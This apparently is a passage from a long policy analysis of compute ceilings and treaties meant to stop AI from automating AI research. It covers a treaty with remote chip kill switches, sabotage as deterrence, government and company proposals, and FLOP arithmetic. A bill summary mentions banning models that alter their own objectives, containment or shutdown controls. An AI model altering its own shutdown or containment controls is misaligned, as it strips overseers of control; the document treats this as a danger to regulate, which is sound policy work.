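In response, an author pointed out that Plan A does try to slow new algorithms. Openness gives companies less reason to invest in discoveries, because rivals can use them at once, and regulators can forbid dangerous lines of work. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe. But openness also encourages discoveries, because many researchers want to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulators.

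Regulators may be unable to stop new training methods from spreading. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data. Academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and dozens of other complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half.

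A version called Plan A* would put most of the restrictions on chips instead, heavily limiting the supply of computing power while letting research on algorithms continue. Its proponent, who works at Lightcone, an organisation whose staff helped to produce the scenario, thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of follow-up questions from the scenario team, accepts that such a version would be easier to enforce than the team's own.

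It would also reduce a danger that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the world accumulates far more chips than it could safely use for unrestricted AI research. If the deal collapsed, companies could turn all of them to that research at once. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, argues that how much this matters depends on what would happen otherwise. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it happens 100 times faster, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion should worry that the extra chips would cause one.

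Kokotajlo calls the restriction on chips a reasonable alternative. He prefers to restrict algorithms because new ones can't be undone and may break existing safety methods. Extra chips could also help with safety, since a world with plenty of them could run a safer kind of AI even if it needed ten times as much computing power.

Restricting chips looks like the better approach for a treaty meant to halt AI development before research is automated. Inspectors can find factories more easily than they can judge ideas, and if the agreement failed, there would be fewer chips for a race. But algorithms would still improve, so restricting chips would delay automated research without ruling it out.

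### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Governments might try to stop automated research without agreeing on any limit. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In their view, rivals would have reason to attack if a state tried to have AI rapidly improve itself, because if they waited they might fall too far behind to respond. To reduce the risk of war, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see what happens inside them.

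Plan A includes a version of this threat to keep both countries in the deal. American chips would stop working unless China regularly sent them an encrypted message, and the United States would have the same power over Chinese chips. Each country would also build new data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

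A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Once most of the economy ran on AI, a government might tolerate a violation rather than accept that loss. Kokotajlo wants the loss to be large so that nobody threatens to destroy chips in a trade dispute, but he admits that a government might back down if it thought the violation would probably turn out fine.

Deterrence also needs a clear trigger. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a company is close to runaway improvement. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, and could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

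Inspections would reduce that risk, but a government that refuses a treaty may refuse inspections too. In the *AI 2040* branch where the United States turns to sabotage, negotiations fail because Washington will not let China check US compliance.

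## What have governments, companies and campaigners proposed?

AI that improves itself became a political issue in 2026. Heads of government, AI executives and members of the US Congress called for tighter control of advanced AI, and many wanted limits on self-improvement in particular. They mostly proposed restricting what AI may do or how soon a company may use a new model for research, and hardly any proposed a limit on training compute.

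### From red lines to the United Nations

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several red lines, or things that no AI should do. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule didn't limit compute, and a company could follow it while AI did nearly all the research, as long as a person approved each step.

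The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the general idea of international red lines for AI to the UN General Assembly in 2025, with the support of more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its supporters wanted governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026.

Governments made a milder proposal at the next General Assembly, in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

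The text sets no compute limit, does not mention self-improvement and leaves the thresholds undefined. A ceiling is meant to prevent a model that crosses a threshold from being trained, and an institution that convenes states after the crossing would be too late to do that. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

Three days later, AI Safety Connect and two other campaign groups asked for more. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use the companies' limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent inspectors could verify, and to start negotiating it immediately.

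This would give negotiators somewhere to start, but the companies' limits are far apart. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, while one of OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. The campaigners don't choose between them or suggest a FLOP figure.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the signatories, also made its own demands. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Companies would need one licence to develop a model and another to release it, and countries would close their markets to companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. Market access may be the only pressure most countries can apply, since they have no leading AI company to regulate. Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* suggested capping training at 10^27 FLOP,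 but the September demands don't include a numerical cap.

A few days later, the institute's policy director proposed in *Statement* (Brakel, 2026) that countries immediately press companies to limit AI self-improvement, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Meanwhile, countries would pay for the hardware verification that a later deal between the United States and China would need.

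### What Washington and Beijing agreed

A ceiling would have little effect without the United States and China, and the prospects of their agreeing to one looked poor in the summer. In July, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while other leaders at the UN General Assembly asked for one.

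Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. Axios reported in September that the two countries had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This resembles an early step in MIRI's gradual route to a treaty, but MIRI wants the two governments to warn each other about large training runs, whereas an incident channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong.

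The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in China's account both countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government announced a limit on training compute or on automated research.

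### What AI companies' staff mean by "pace"

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raised the possibility of slowing AI development. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Gordon Goldstein, quotes the company's view that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic added that this would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. Goldstein thinks the company was right to issue the warning but understated how hard an agreement would be.

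In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned in a letter that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify when those tools should be used or how much they should slow development, and they did not propose a compute limit.

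Proposals to "pace" AI development use the word in different ways. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability, which could include a ceiling. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, uses the word more loosely. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not turning on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000.

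The difference matters for a ceiling because someone who agrees with Eth may be content with AI progress at its present speed, which is already enough to make a fixed ceiling less effective over time. The vague wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it also makes them poor evidence of support for any particular limit.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved towards stronger rules over the same months. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws, chip export controls and better data were no longer enough. In September he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and the US government called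 the idea a hoax. Later that month Amodei told the UN that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

His November essay outlines a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a major model or use it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. A company would also have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and it could not train or use a model above certain capability thresholds without corresponding progress in safety and security.

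Any limit on automated AI research has to draw a line between routine and extreme uses of models. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, models might build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. In the passages that Häggström quotes, he proposes drawing the line with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

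A rule based on dates has the advantage that nobody has to measure what share of the research AI is doing. Inspectors would still have to decide which models were "significantly" stronger and which work counted as improving capabilities. A company could also keep using its previous model for the research during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. It lasts 14 days and is shorter partly because of pressure from investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that the new model may still do safety and security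 work during the 14 days, and that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that only six more generations of models separate the start of runaway improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, in which case the waits would gain 84 days in total. The number of generations is a guess, but he is right that the wait does little. Lifland expected even the longer version to delay full automation by only about two months. Postponing the next training run by six weeks probably matters more, though it happens only once, while the wait would apply to every new frontier model.

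Amodei's capability thresholds are the part of his plan closest to a ceiling, since they could stop a training run. But he proposes no compute limit and still opposes a general pause. Someone could therefore support his whole plan and still expect companies to automate AI research within a few years.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of an Axios report, reports both his charge and OpenAI's view that companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Sacks had argued in September that companies worried about the pace could simply slow down. He wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to keep AI companies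 careful, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Some details of Amodei's plan count against the charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Brakel had warned against such a shield in September. The rules would also spare small companies, and the wait would hurt whichever company had the strongest new model. Anthropic might still benefit, because the power to block training could keep a competitor from catching up.

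Sacks has a point that Anthropic could do more alone. It asks for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but waits 14 days itself. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a real fear that competitors would use the time to overtake it.

Liability is a particularly weak way to control automated research. A court can award damages after a product injures someone, but a model that does AI research may make the next dangerous model far cheaper to train without injuring anyone itself. If that later model caused a catastrophe, no company could pay the damages.

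### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest American bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like an early ceiling, the ban on precursors is meant to stop development before the dangerous system exists.

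It is hard to decide what counts as a precursor. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill's definition includes systems people already use. If so, the bill would be stricter than the MIRI agreement, which leaves existing models in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on only recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

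Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill with a similar aim. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

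The summary of Khanna's proposal does not include a compute ceiling, but the agency would license training and regulate advanced chips, so it could presumably impose one. Khanna also wants the administration to seek enforceable agreements that would deter China from building dangerous AI. He consulted MIRI and METR, among others.

Under these bans, a company could argue that its model does not improve itself, because a person still chooses the goals or starts each training run. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a less ambitious bill from June, is worded more precisely. According to IFP, companies would have to report any model used in-house that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Today's best models probably accelerate research enough to qualify, but "when unprompted" could exclude them because they usually do so when somebody has asked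 them to. The bill would require only a report, so a loose definition would do less damage there than in a ban.

### Preparing without stopping

IFP's August report sets out the most developed position between a ban and leaving companies alone. IFP thinks there is real evidence of progress towards fully automated research, but considers the effects on AI capabilities and the resulting dangers much less certain. It recommends 23 preparatory measures, chosen to be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It does not argue that the present level of automation justifies restrictions.

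Much of the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Department of Commerce. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. CAISI would write guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk and specify how much human oversight automated research needs. The guidelines would also explain how a company that crossed a threshold should move researchers and chips to safer work, such as defences against AI-enabled attacks.

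IFP also wants work on verification to begin now. CAISI and the industry would build prototypes, test them on real hardware and eventually construct a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. American and Chinese officials would use their new dialogue to draft guidelines and prepare for verification. IFP thinks the United States could probably already enforce domestic rules through the courts, but that doing so alone might put its companies at a disadvantage.

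IFP favours preparing partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. A ban would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems.

IFP's plan has no compute ceiling, and crossing its thresholds would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources elsewhere. By then the model that crossed them would already exist, and officials would have to act while its developer was making faster progress than before. IFP also wants tighter controls on chip exports, to extend the American lead and gain time and leverage. This could persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants an agreement mainly to stay ahead.

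Even so, anyone who wants a ceiling has good reason to support most of these measures. A treaty would need verification technology and officials who understand AI research, and both take years to develop. The dispute is over whether governments can safely wait for a threshold before they restrict anything. That question has become more urgent since IFP published its report in August, because about three months later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

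### Wide agreement on the danger, little on a number

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | Nothing directly | Capability thresholds, undefined |
| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement | A common threshold, still to be negotiated |
| Future of Life Institute | Recursive self-improvement | A halt, with licences for other development |
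| Company staff | The pace of automated AI development | Left open |
| Amodei | Training some models, and using new ones for research | Capability thresholds and a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and its precursors | A list of traits |
| Khanna | Models that improve themselves | A ban until an agency approves |
| IFP | The riskiest automated research | Thresholds for CAISI to set |

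People who want to stop AI development and people who want to keep building it can both oppose "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), because doing so doesn't require anyone to give up anything today. A training compute limit stated in FLOP would end that agreement, because each company could calculate whether its next model was legal and each government could see how much of its industry it was giving up.

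There are also good reasons to avoid a numerical limit. A rule against AI self-improvement applies to the activity people fear, even when a company uses models it already has, but rivals could not easily check each other's compliance. A domestic law can work without a numerical limit if inspectors have access to companies and courts can punish violations. An agreement between the United States and China would at first lack such inspectors and courts, so its negotiators would probably need a numerical limit.

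## How far below today's largest models would the ceiling sit?

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The largest publicly known training run used about 500 times that much compute, but some capable models that anyone can download used only four or five times the ceiling. A run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. At the same price per operation, the largest known run would cost about $500 million.

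### Proposed limits and actual models

The downloadable models are DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

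| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit at this level | Models trained with about this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts (Scher and colleagues) | The 2020 image model in Epoch AI's worked example |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of older models (Scher and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, used less |
| 10^24 | Ban on training (Scher and colleagues, Miotti, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | DeepSeek-V2 |
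| 4–5 × 10^24 | None | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | Regulation (PauseAI and European law) | Inflection-2 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | Bilge's ceiling for a joint laboratory, at 2.5 × 10^25 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 5 × 10^26 | None | Grok-3, Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's suggested cap | None known |

Some of these figures are rough because, when a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But the proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than any such error. Aguirre's ceiling would permit a training run twice the size of Grok 4's, while Bilge's is barely above the compute used to train GPT-4.

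### The frontier in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest training run by December 2026 would use 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about ten times as much as Grok 4 and 5,000 times the proposed ceiling. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether anyone has trained a model that large.

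Anthropic's models appear to be much smaller. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the company says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could have used more, because the company said only "most". He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP.

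These figures matter more for the ceiling than Grok 4's, because the best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon, was probably trained with less than 100 times the compute that the ceiling would allow. No compute figure is public for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers credited with a fourfold uplift. Negotiators would struggle to choose a ceiling without such numbers. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that AI companies know how much compute each model took and could publish it right away.

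The biggest run also doesn't always produce the best model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's methods were worse than its rivals'. Measuring the ceiling against the largest run therefore exaggerates how far a permitted model would be behind the best ones.

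### Turning a gap in compute into years

Algorithmic progress gradually closes any such gap. The time it takes is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If efficiency triples every year, it improves 243-fold in five years and 729-fold in six, so it closes a gap of 500 in about 5.7 years. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold, which give very different answers:

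| Gap above 10^24 FLOP | Example | At 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | gpt-oss-120B | 1.5 years | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 times | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 500 times | Grok 4 | 5.7 years | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 times | A run on the fivefold trend, December 2026 | 7.8 years | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The 5.7 years are how long developers would need to improve their methods before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that used 2025 methods. The ceiling would not take AI back to 2019, because developers could use newer methods and far more compute than went into that year's leading models.

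Comparing a permitted model with past frontier models requires counting both improvements in methods and growth in training compute. If methods improve threefold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, the frontier advances 15-fold a year, and a 500-fold gap equals about 2.3 years of progress. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in July 2025 would then have been about as capable as the best models of March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. If methods instead improve 60-fold a year, it would have matched the best models of mid-2024.

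The allowed level has risen since then. At ten times a year, developers could have trained a model as good as gpt-oss-120B within the ceiling from about spring 2026. At three times a year, they could do so from early 2027.

The conversion assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, but many help large runs more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a network design that saves 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If efficiency under the ceiling improved only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, closing the 500-fold gap would take about 15 years.

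### From research ability to a number

The capability target, a model that falls clearly short of automating AI research, also implies a compute figure. One candidate is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave Anthropic's engineers no clear benefit. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.

Better methods have since made the same ability cheaper, and they will make it cheaper still before any treaty takes effect. MIRI roughly imagines that its agreement would need one to two years. With 18 months, counted from November 2026, the compute needed to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls as follows:

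| Date | At 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| November 2026 | 5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 |
| May 2028 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^19 |

If progress is threefold a year, the result is almost exactly the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. If it is tenfold, the ceiling would have to be about 50 times lower, close to the level at which their monitoring starts. If it is 60-fold, a single H100 could do the training in less than a day, and no treaty could prevent that. Progress that fast is unlikely to last for three years at such small scales, but MIRI itself thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold.

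The ceiling also depends on the starting model. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was stronger but still far from running a research programme by itself. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. Starting from Claude Opus 4 would make the ceilings for 2026 and 2028 about 6 to 12 times higher. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the ceiling much more, so negotiators who wanted a well-founded number would have to measure that rate first.

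### Reasons to go lower

These calculations leave no margin for error, and MIRI gives several reasons to want one. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train an automated AI researcher. Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a larger training run will improve a model's guesses at the next word. But the formulas don't predict which useful abilities will come with better guesses, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

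Tests of finished models help only a little in setting a ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them to adjust the ceiling over time, but want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Compute can also be a misleading measure of capability. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, was trained with almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's method would have given an estimate 4.6 times as high based on its test scores.

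A model can also improve after its main training run through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that can add skills such as using software tools. Scher and colleagues limit each fine-tuning run to 10^23 FLOP but do not specify whether successive runs count toward a combined total. A developer might therefore train a model to just under the ceiling and then fine-tune it several times. Inspectors could refuse the extra runs, since they must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP.

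Letting a model work longer on each problem has a similar effect. Ruiloba Portilla found that generating 14 times as much text could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute on science questions. If the same held for research tasks, someone with enough chips for inference could get the results of a 10^25 FLOP model from a legal model, at least until the extra text stopped helping.

A small model can also learn from a larger one through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model for thousands of worked solutions and trains the smaller one on them. This could weaken the ceiling considerably, because the draft leaves strong older models in use and counts only the operations that adjust the new model's parameters. It would not count the compute used to generate the worked solutions, although Aguirre's accounting rules would.

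Inspectors could stop distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP, because they would see all the training data and have to approve the methods, including ways of generating data. Nobody would check smaller runs. The margin needed to allow for distillation is hard to estimate, because the compute it saves depends on the task and on how good the older model is.

The ceiling needs its largest margin to allow for improvements in training methods before the treaty takes effect. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after one to two years a training run would match one that uses three to nine times as much compute with today's methods. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the range would be 10 to 100 times. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years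 of progress at the slower rate. A similar invention just after the signing would use up most of a tenfold margin.

### Is 10^24 needlessly low?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, and none of them has caused a catastrophe. A ceiling at the level of the largest run so far would seem safe and would let companies keep building better models for medicine, education and ordinary software.

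A higher ceiling would also be easier to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24. It accepts that a ceiling set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

MIRI replies that setting the ceiling too high would be very dangerous and that nobody knows how high is too high. The drafters believe that today's leading models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and they hope that the dangerous level is well above these models. Because they can't tell how far above, they recommend keeping new models below the frontier. People could keep using the older, larger models in the meantime, so they would lose only future improvements.

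The safety record of large runs also applies only to the methods those runs used. Suppose a ceiling takes effect in July 2028, and negotiators want it to permit nothing more capable than a run of Grok 4's size could produce in July 2025. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the ceiling should be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a ceiling of 10^24 would be 20 times too strict. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the ceiling should be 5 × 10^23, and 10^24 would be too generous. Someone who considers 10^24 needlessly low must believe that algorithmic progress is near the slow end of the estimates, or that much of it won't help small runs.

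A model can greatly speed up AI research without harming anyone, so the absence of a catastrophe is also the wrong test for a ceiling aimed at automated research. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly with models that took 10^26 FLOP or less to train, so a ceiling at Grok 4's level would permit the kind of model it was supposed to prevent. A ceiling somewhat above 10^24 FLOP might be safe if negotiators could show that progress was slow, but they can't show that from the safety record of past models.

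### Models that already exist

A ceiling on new training does not remove existing models. If those models can do a substantial part of AI research, the best of them, rather than the ceiling, determines how much of the research AI can do.

The draft lets people keep using every model that predates it, including openly released ones. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models, so people could run these models on clusters too small to require monitoring under the draft.

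The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent anyone from greatly improving the old models. It is only 2% of the compute that went into gpt-oss-120B, but a little further training can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek made R1 by training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason before it answers. Scher and colleagues' rounded figures for the two models suggest that this step took several times 10^23 FLOP. The limit would probably have prevented it, but might allow a more efficient version.

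The limit is also harder to enforce than the main ceiling. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, compared with two years for 10^24. Someone could therefore use up the whole allowance on an unmonitored cluster. Training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it, so such a cluster would suit medium-sized models better than the largest ones.

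The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush. It covers any model that exists when the agreement takes effect, so a company that expected the treaty could train the largest model it could afford and finish just before then. A lower ceiling would make that model more valuable. Negotiators could reduce the incentive by exempting only models finished before the talks began, but they would then need a way to verify when each one was trained.

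Barnett would permit the use of existing models because he thinks they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. But he also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop dangerous ones, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the best models may be close to doing so. If a model were catastrophically dangerous, he would have governments monitor inference even on small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

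Scher and colleagues allow for such a change, since their definition of dangerous AI activities can expand while the agreement is in force. Members could add the use of old models for AI research to that definition, unless the United States or China vetoed it. An AI company would need thousands of chips to run a whole research programme, and inspectors could check for this in the declared data centres. They would be much less likely to find one copy of a downloaded model on a small cluster.

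Models that only their developers hold are easier to control because the weights are in fewer places. Governments could keep them in guarded data centres and forbid their use for research, although they could never prove to each other that no copies remained elsewhere. They lose this option once a company publishes the weights. A government that wants to keep a ceiling possible therefore has a reason to stop the open release of models that are good at AI research well before it agrees on the ceiling's level.

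## Would partly automated research wear the ceiling away?

Under a fixed ceiling, the best model anyone may legally train gets better every year as methods improve, and it can help with the research that improves the next one. If nothing stopped this, a model trained under the ceiling could eventually automate AI research.

### How the ceiling loses its effect

Suppose governments set the ceiling at a hundredth of the compute that training an automated researcher would take with today's methods. If human researchers cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, that margin lasts 4.2 years. Now suppose the permitted models make research 1.5 times as fast in the first year, twice as fast in the second and three times as fast in the third. The first two years then bring 3.5 years' worth of progress, and the margin runs out less than three months into the third.

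Nobody in this example breaks a rule, and the models only ever do part of the research. Even if research settled at twice its old speed instead of continuing to accelerate, the margin would last only half as long.

Barnett describes two kinds of damage to the ceiling. Once a legal run in a monitored data centre can produce a dangerous model, governments have to lower the ceiling. Lowering it no longer helps once a cluster too small to monitor can produce such a model, because inspectors don't know where to look.

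### Threefold or sixtyfold a year

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered data on about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. They then fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its parameters and training data grow:

error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

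The effective amounts are the real ones multiplied by factors that represent better methods and grow at a steady rate each year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from the later stages of training. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least compute that any model had used to reach that score, and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual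 scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two or three models.

One critic objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used compute inefficiently. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the objection and predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall nearly 13-fold in the following year, still a much faster fall than threefold. Scher predicted 20-fold.

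*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a third approach. It compares models of different sizes from the same family to see how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods. The result depends heavily on a few families of Llama models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | First stage of training | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, with updated data |
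| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the first stage | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 20×, as an overall judgement | 2× to 200× |

Developers have given figures near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

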